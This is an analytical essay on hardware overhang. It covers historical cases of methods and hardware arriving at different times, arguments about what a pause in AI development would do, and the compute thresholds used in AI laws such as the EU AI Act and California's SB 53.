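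In 1993 two French engineers, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, presented *turbo codes*, which came very close to Shannon's limit. Their decoder, like Gallager's, improved its guesses over many rounds. Researchers trying to explain its success soon rediscovered Gallager's codes, which worked at least as well. Like GPT-2, turbo codes showed that the gains were real, but in this case a technique for achieving them had already been published.

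The shortage of computing had also kept Gallager from learning how good his codes were. He had too little machine time to test cases in which decoding errors were rarer than about one in 10,000, which mattered most in practice. He told MIT News he had suspected the codes might not be very good. Later researchers let the number of checks vary from bit to bit, and Costello and Forney say this was the only extension needed to get very close to Shannon's limit. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) describes the codes as the most widely used error-correction method of their kind.

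### One MIPS for thirty years

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec argued that AI as a whole had waited for machines. He wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

The reason was money. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says that AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Their budgets per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. After 1990 budgets could not fall much further, and ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. Programs that read text and recognised speech began to work in the same years. Chess had been an exception throughout, because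 computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

Moravec had made the basic argument more than twenty years earlier. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each of ten images per second. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million pixels:

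1,000 × 10 × 160 = 1.6 million

The computer was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. He complained that researchers were spending their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power. He also used Moravec's arithmetic to argue that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate the solution slowly. Applying all 1,000 operations to a single image would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

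McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. But in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

The slow-demonstration argument works well against anyone who claims to have the method already. It is much weaker if researchers need the machine to find the method or to train it. At one FLOP per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 15,000 years to train AlexNet. Moravec was therefore right about vision by the methods that eventually worked. McCarthy could reply that some undiscovered program would have needed far less computing, but nobody can test that claim until someone writes the program.

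Chess is the best evidence for McCarthy's view. In 2007 he predicted that better understanding would lead to chess programs that do far less computation than those of the day. Hippke's experiments showed that Stockfish could reach Kasparov's level while searching less than a 100,000th as many positions as Deep Blue. A 1989 PC would have needed a minute or two per move, and a 1-MIPS machine perhaps ten minutes, if the program fitted in its memory. But no 1-MIPS machine could have played the test games that Stockfish's developers needed to find its methods.

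The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much processing. Those researchers chose problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge. Hanson also asked whether funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

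Moravec replied that giving 99% of AI sites' equipment to the remaining 1% would have put them about seven years ahead in computing power, with serious political consequences. When Hanson pressed the point, Moravec added that ten researchers could not do enough trial and error, however fast their machines. This concession makes the supply of ideas a separate limit. Moravec's figures show that AI researchers were short of computing power, but not that this was all they lacked. He later made a narrower claim in *Ripples and Puddles*, allowing that the hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning but calling the idea "preposterous for sensing".

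### The kind of machine matters too

MIPS and FLOP/s measure how much computing power a machine has, but not how well its hardware suits a particular method. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is neural networks, which did poorly on ordinary processors and well on GPUs.

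Linear programming is an even clearer example. The simplex method suits ordinary processors and first-order methods suit GPUs, so a researcher's opinion of the two could easily depend on which machine they had. The transformer was similarly lucky to suit the available hardware. During training it can process all the tokens of a passage together, while an LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured don't include this advantage, because they counted operations rather than time.

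Gallager's codes may have lost this lottery. Gallager sketched a decoder that would handle all the bits of a block at once, using simple circuits whose number grew in proportion to the block's length. For a 504-bit block, it might have needed roughly as much circuitry as one large computer, instead of thousands of computers. Nobody had a strong enough reason to build it. How long the codes had to wait for a machine therefore depends on whether we count only machines on sale or also those that could have been built.

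But there was a good economic reason to avoid special machines. Moravec told Hanson that robotics groups had repeatedly built their own, and that each machine took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less money. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop workstation provided 20.

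Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but search and learning, two general methods that can use more computation, keep overtaking those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. He thought researchers make this mistake because they plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which is reasonable for a single project but badly wrong over ten years.

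Sutton's account fits the history of text prediction, where counting words and later training large networks worked better than writing rules of grammar. It fits chess less well if read as a claim that progress came mostly from hardware, because better methods contributed at least half of the recent gains. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that successful learning systems also contain a lot of human design. The shared filters of convolutional networks are one example.

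Hooker's argument qualifies Sutton's. Cheaper computing favours methods that can use more of it, but which methods can do so depends on which operations the chips run efficiently. Her claim is harder to test than his because most of the ideas that lost out left no results to compare.

### Data as a third input

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and entrepreneur, proposed in 2016 that both sides had overlooked the real shortage. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he took six well-known advances in AI and counted the years since somebody had published the main algorithm and since the main dataset had become available:

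| Advance | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation system, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's quiz program Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that AI might have been limited more by datasets than by algorithms. ImageNet is good evidence for this, but the comparison as a whole is weak.

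He chose the "most publicized" advances of thirty years, so the sample contains only successes and leaves out any large dataset that led to nothing for fifteen years. He also dated algorithms and datasets differently. He dated each algorithm by an early ancestor, such as the convolutional network of 1989 for GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet's own design was new in 2014. He dated Watson's data by its latest update, although Wikipedia had existed since 2001. Using the earliest version of both, or the latest version of both, would shrink the difference considerably.

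Some of the datasets were also not very important. Deep Blue's dataset was a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games that helped with openings, but Hippke found that opening libraries make little difference to a program's strength. The Atari player's dataset was software for running old video games, and the program produced its own training data by playing the games.

The comparison's largest omission is hardware. Deep Blue's extra chips and AlexNet's graphics cards had been available for less than two years, so the same reasoning would make hardware the limit in both cases. A short lag shows only which ingredient arrived last, and even that can mislead, because people often collect data once they expect to be able to use it. Google, for example, gathered the text for its translation system in the same year as the result.

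GPT-2, which came out after Wissner-Gross's analysis, reverses his pattern because its data was available before its algorithm. Google had processed a trillion words of web text by 2006, thirteen years before GPT-2, while the transformer came just two years before it. If we date the algorithm from Elman's 1990 network instead, it came 29 years before GPT-2, and the pattern holds.

### The cases side by side

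Each wait in this table runs from the year the items in the second column were available to the first clear success. The dates are approximate, and choosing a different starting point would change several of the waits by years.

| Case | What existed first | What was missing | Wait | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess on a PC | Fast enough PCs, mid-1990s | Better search and evaluation | About 10 years | Many small improvements |
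| Strong amateur Go | Random-play method, 1993 | A growing search tree | 13 years | Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 |
| Gomory's cuts | Published method, 1958 | A reliable way to use them | About 40 years | Better solvers, late 1990s |
| Linear programming on GPUs | Easily programmable GPUs, 2006 | A method that suits them | About 17 years | First-order methods on GPUs, 2023 |
| Factoring RSA-260 | The sieve, and GPUs with enough memory, about 2020 | A GPU program | Up to 6 years | A port made with AI agents, 2026 |
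| Recognising objects in photographs | Trained convolutional networks, 1989 | Labelled photographs and affordable computing | 23 years | ImageNet and GPUs, 2012 |
| A model like GPT-2 | BlueGene/L, 2005, and web text | The training recipe and a reason to pay | About 14 years | The transformer and OpenAI's funding, 2019 |
| Statistical prediction of text | Shannon's method, 1948 | Memory, digital text and interest | About 40 years | Larger computers and text collections, 1980s |
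| Gallager's codes | The codes and their decoder, 1960 | Cheap decoding and proof of their value | About 35 years | Turbo codes, 1993, and cheap chips |

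## What do the cases imply for arguments about hardware overhang?

Waits seem to have ended more abruptly when fewer pieces were missing. Chess programs needed many small improvements, and their ratings rose steadily. Go programs of the early 2000s lacked mainly one thing, a growing search tree, and gained 11 or 12 ranks within a few years of getting it. The version of CPLEX that added Gomory's cuts and other neglected ideas was about ten times as fast as the previous one. A late discovery can therefore cause a jump in performance on existing machines.

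In AI, such a discovery would have to bring a very large gain to stand out. The compute used to train frontier language models grows about 5-fold a year, so a tenfold gain from a new method would equal about 17 months of growth, and a 1,000-fold gain would equal a little over four years. The transformer's gain over the LSTM may have exceeded 1,000-fold at GPT-2's scale. But developers adopted the transformer when their machines were smaller and its gain was below 100-fold, so they reached the larger gain in steps. A sudden 1,000-fold gain would require everyone to overlook a method until machines were big enough for its advantage to reach that size.

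Much of the public argument is instead about a pause overhang. The dispute is over what would happen if governments stopped AI development for some years and then allowed it again.

### The argument against a pause

The argument has four premises:

1. A law or agreement stops developers from building more capable AI for a fixed period.
2. Chips keep improving during that period, and factories keep making them.
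3. The pause ends, and developers can do everything they could do before.
4. Developers quickly put the accumulated hardware to use, so capabilities rise much faster than they would have without the pause.

People who accept these premises often conclude that a pause would make AI more dangerous. As AI Impacts describes the worry, safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next one arrived. In AI Impacts' sketch, capabilities only climb back to their old trend after the pause, so the argument doesn't require AI to end up further ahead than it would have been without one. The disagreement is about whether a late, steep climb is worse than an early, gradual one.

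Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at OpenAI thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. This reasoning is close to Sandberg's 2010 argument that a late arrival would be more abrupt. It also suits a company that wants to build AGI soon, though it may still be right.

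In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman accepted part of the argument but expected a smaller and less harmful jump in training compute. He thought the price of compute was not the main limit on the largest training runs. Nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on training a language model, although several companies had the money. If something other than price was limiting spending, several years of cheaper chips would enlarge the next run by less than one would expect from the fall in price alone.

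### A search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He took several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries, most of which tracked a technology's cost and output over time, and from 21 case studies in an AI Impacts project on abrupt progress. He searched the graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a match as an overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

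The closest match was the land speed record. It rose until 1939, stayed the same until 1947, and didn't rise significantly until 1963. The Second World War shifted industry to more urgent work, but engineers also developed the jet engine during the war. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger suspects that somebody would have used a jet engine sooner if the field had been more important.

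Optical fibre matches the expected shape better, but its pause had an internal cause. Most generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought faster growth. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design approached its limits and sped up when a new design replaced it.

Heninger excluded these two cases because they show little about the effects of a ban, but they are useful evidence about missing methods. The fibre case suggests that a technology can improve suddenly when several missing pieces have to come together, which is also a fair description of image recognition in 2012.

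Heninger found little evidence in bans that were later reversed. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. He found no comparable cost figures from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He also points out that people don't expect overhang in other fields. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules drove construction costs up. Its supporters think looser rules could cut costs tenfold. Extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply a millionfold cut, which nobody expects.

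The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are weak evidence for an overhang, though they look more promising than the previous cases. They nearly ended battleship construction for over a decade, and the United States then built warships at enormous speed in the 1940s, but the world war explains that growth without any overhang.

Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples:

- **Temporary bans rarely end cleanly.** The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence. Scientists lifted a 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments after a conference the next year, but replaced it with strict guidelines. The rules are still tighter than they were before the moratorium.
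- **A ban ends the hype.** Investors and students put their money and careers elsewhere. The money might return quickly, but skilled people would take longer.
- **A ban reduces demand for the input.** Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving without them. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs, so a pause in AI would probably slow GPU progress too.

A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that many technologies show no overhang because research into the technology itself limits them. In AI, the reader argued, the limit may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses. The land speed record supports this reply, since record-breakers depended on engines and progress resumed when they got better ones. But the reply doesn't address Heninger's point that bans rarely end cleanly, and it depends on somebody continuing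 to buy chips during the pause.

The search is also weaker evidence than it may seem from the several hundred graphs. Very few of those technologies can have faced an outside ban that lasted while their main input improved and then ended completely, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. Heninger considers overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but not the default result of a pause.

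### Five years of chips

The amount of hardware that would accumulate depends mainly on whether people keep spending more on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI puts the rate since 2023 at 49%. The total computing power of new chips has grown faster because buyers also spend more. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

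The table shows what each rate would produce in a five-year pause. The last column converts the result into years of normal growth in training compute, at 5-fold a year:

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Equivalent in normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, historical rate | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 10 months |
| Price-performance, recent rate | 1.49-fold | 7.3-fold | 15 months |
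| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 2.8 years |
| Training compute without a pause | 5-fold | 3,125-fold | 5 years |

If price-performance is the only thing that improves and developers return with their old budgets, they can train with 4 to 7 times as much compute as before. That would be a noticeable jump, but AI would still be about four years behind its old trend.

If chip sales keep growing, the jump could be much larger. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $525 million today at the rental price MIT FutureTech used. In five years, a run 98 times as large would cost about $7 billion if chips improve by 49% a year. Large developers could afford this, since OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

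But it is hard to see who would pay for so many chips if nobody was allowed to develop the technology further. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which, together with a 49% improvement in price-performance, gives almost exactly the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Five more years of 70% growth would multiply that by 14, to about $14 trillion a year.

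A pause might still let companies sell access to existing models. Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), so chip sales could keep growing for a while on existing uses alone. The most likely result is somewhere between the two assumptions. In a longer pause, it would probably be closer to the smaller jump, because customers would run out of new uses for old models.

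The comparison with 3,125-fold growth may also exaggerate how far behind AI would be. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has been growing faster than the total supply, which can continue only until they hold most of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. Suppose that without a pause, training compute would have grown 5-fold a year for two years and then 2.5-fold a year for three, or 390-fold in total. A 98-fold increase in chips would then leave developers short by only a factor of four. The pause argument is therefore stronger than the table suggests if chip sales keep growing.

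None of these figures includes better methods. If a pause forbids only large training runs, researchers can keep improving methods on small ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) opposes rules that delay training, partly because they would create an "algorithmic overhang" of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain for small runs in ten years, or about 4.5-fold in five. Some of the new methods might bring much larger gains at full scale, but researchers could not test them there until the pause ended.

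### How fast developers can use spare hardware

From 2012 onwards, AI researchers did roughly what the fourth premise describes. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, with little change during booms and slumps in AI research.

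Better chips account for only a small part of the growth after 2012. At the old rate, training compute would have grown 7-fold over the same years, which leaves a factor of more than 40,000 to explain. *AI and compute* attributes most of the growth to researchers who repeatedly found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000 at their launch price, while the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost several million dollars.

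Enough chips existed in 2012 for much larger training runs, but using them took five years of work. Until 2014, most researchers used one to eight GPUs, because few had the equipment and software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the largest projects used 10 to 100. Beyond that, dividing the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns, until very large batches and other new techniques made it useful to add more. Training compute grew extremely fast, by more than tenfold a year, but still gradually.

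At that pace, developers would need almost two years after a pause to make full use of 98 times as much compute. At the 5-fold annual growth of recent years, they would need nearly three. Their experience running clusters of many thousands of chips would give them an advantage at the start, but raising a budget from half a billion dollars to $7 billion is harder than raising one from $1,000 to a few million.

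Andy Jones expected a much faster response to GPT-3. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), he argued that companies could already build far more powerful systems than any that existed. He thought that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies.

The larger projects took years to arrive. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, a 100-fold increase in compute takes about 2 years and 10 months. Google's language model PaLM, announced in April 2022, used only about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

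Jones was much closer on cost. He estimated that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would cost $1 billion, and renting Grok 4's compute today would cost about half that.

The possible obstacles he listed himself explain part of the delay. He mentioned the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of connecting so many of them, and he thought testing the necessary algorithms might take longer than a few months. Rival laboratories' doubts about larger models also caused delay, but such doubts would matter much less after a pause, because everyone now knows that scaling up worked. The engineering problems would remain, since nobody would have run a cluster 98 times larger than today's.

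### Many copies of one model

Developers can put a new model on existing chips much faster than they can build a larger model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, a third of what training takes, because it skips the backward pass. At the same utilisation, the chips that trained a model can therefore generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on in the time training took.

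For the model of 10²⁶ FLOP in FutureTech's calculation, D is about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. If training took three months, the same chips could generate 54 trillion tokens in the next three. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second without stopping produces about 390 million in that time, so:

54 trillion ÷ 390 million ≈ 140,000 copies

The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of the utilisation, the training chips could run about 14,000 copies. FutureTech's figures imply about 32,000 H100s for this training run, so each copy would need two or three chips. Training other large models generally takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, and running a copy takes a few at most.

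The number is far larger if it includes the chips that developers use for other purposes. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected how many chips factories could produce from 2025 to 2027, based on the supply of the fast memory the chips need, and multiplied this by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. They estimated that agents based on the most capable models, running nonstop, would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent would work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so this means roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

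No single developer would have all of these chips. OpenAI had perhaps 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and used some of it for research and training. Even a tenth of the projected chips could run 3 million to 17 million copies of a top model, which is consistent with the millions that devrandom expects.

The number of AI copies that available hardware can run is also growing faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li compared chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents, and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

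If demand is outgrowing supply, as Sevilla finds, most of this hardware is already in use. But a many-copies overhang doesn't need idle hardware, because an operator can replace an old model with a new one on the same chips whenever the new model's work is worth more.

This makes the many-copies argument the best supported of the three, but its conclusion is narrower than people sometimes claim. Copies can greatly increase the effect of a jump in capability, but they don't produce the jump. If each model is only slightly better than the last, an operator replaces millions of agents with millions of slightly better ones. The change would be abrupt only if the new model could do important work that the old one could not do at all. Li and Bye also warn that there may be a glut of agents if demand doesn't keep up.

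A pause could make that kind of change more abrupt. If chip sales continued while companies sold access to old models, developers could run far more copies of the first new model after the pause than they could have when the pause began. They could do this without learning how to train on the extra chips.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay and said that no security incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if necessary.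 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

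Accumulated hardware can't explain much of why a six-week delay set progress back by only two or three days, so this almost complete catch-up supports the pause argument less than it seems to. In six weeks, the computing power of newly sold chips grows by about 11% at the recent rate, and price-performance by about 5%. A likelier explanation is that Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued, which is closer to annawang's algorithmic overhang.

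Estimates for other restrictions support this explanation. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop future ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to Gould and Bostock, the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure, moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety research.

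| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for new models | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for new models | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
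| Moving compute away from capabilities research, with a 15% cap | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits for superintelligence cause delays longer than the waits themselves, probably because they recur with every new model, while the late training run happens only once.

These results come from a model, not observations. The model covers a period in which AI does more and more of the research on its successors, so anything that leaves this research running will appear to have little effect. The AI Futures Project also takes a side in the debate, since it wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

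It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought somebody at Anthropic would probably expose such a trick.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead without much changing the date when dangerous capabilities first appear.

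Hardware overhang plays little part in Amodei and Lifland's disagreement about a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. Lifland replies that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

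Larsen and Dean's plan would face the overhang problem more directly. Chips that serve customers bring in money to buy more chips, and a developer could move them back to research as soon as the cap ended. Larsen and Dean say governments should use the year gained to adopt a more durable policy. If governments failed to do so, developers could return to capabilities research with more hardware than they had when the cap began.

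## What do the cases imply for laws triggered by training compute?

A law with a *compute threshold* applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. It works only while that amount remains a fair guide to what a model can do. Chess shows how quickly this can change. Suppose a government in 1997 had regulated champion-level chess computers, defining them as machines that search at least 23 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue did. By 2016, Stockfish 8 could play at that level while searching fewer than 137,000 positions per move, so the law would not have applied to it. By this rough comparison, the number of positions needed fell about 1.9-fold a year for 19 years.

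### The laws as they stand

None of the laws in this table forbids anyone to train a model of any size. They impose duties on developers who cross a threshold:

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | In force | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
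| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notice to the European Commission, safety tests, measures against risks, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | Public reports on models; for large companies, also a published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, including incident reports |
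| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |

The EU's higher threshold creates a presumption that developers can dispute. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is classed as a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials presume that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

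The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

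The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Developers who exceed only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Those who also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks as well, defined in the analysis as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths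 or $1 billion in damage. These larger developers choose their own standards, since the law requires them only to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* adds that they must send their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

New York's final law covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version applied only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. The state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

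The revoked federal order also required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast network connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the order's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the two thresholds were well matched.

### Proposed limits for treaties

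Some researchers want governments to prohibit large training runs by treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that name a limit. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose 10²⁷, as does Anthony Aguirre.

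At the rental price MIT FutureTech used, a run at the lowest limit would cost about $1 million and a run at the highest about $1 billion. The proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP also require a licence for anything above 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP and any cluster with the power of 16 H100 chips. A cluster that size would need about five years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

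### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

If the compute needed for some capability falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to drop from one level to another is:

years = ln(old compute / new compute) / ln(annual factor)

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites annual factors from 3 to 60. The table adds two other estimates from the previous research on efficiency:

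| Annual fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The rates differ so much mainly because researchers measured different things. They got the slowest rate by holding model size and the amount of data fixed, and the two fastest by tracking only the most efficient model at each level of capability.

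For a law, the most efficient developer matters more than the average one, because a threshold starts to fail as soon as anyone can get the capability below it. Lawmakers should therefore take the fast rates seriously over a year or two, but extending them further is hard to justify. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would, within three years, take less compute than GPT-2 did. Some of the fastest gains may also depend on first training large teacher models.

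Progress may also be much less smooth than the formula assumes. If AI training became ten times more efficient in one step, as CPLEX did in a single version, a capability that had needed compute at California's threshold would need only the compute at the EU's.

### Should the number go up or down?

The EU's threshold has also drawn the opposite complaint, that it covers too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. At MIT FutureTech's price, such a run now costs about $10.5 million, and it will cost about $2 million in 2030 if price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

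Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow. At growth of 5-fold a year, it has to rise tenfold every 17 months. Barnett wants to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger, so the threshold in *The Closing Window* has to fall as methods improve. One threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the EU's threshold, but these can justify changes in opposite directions.

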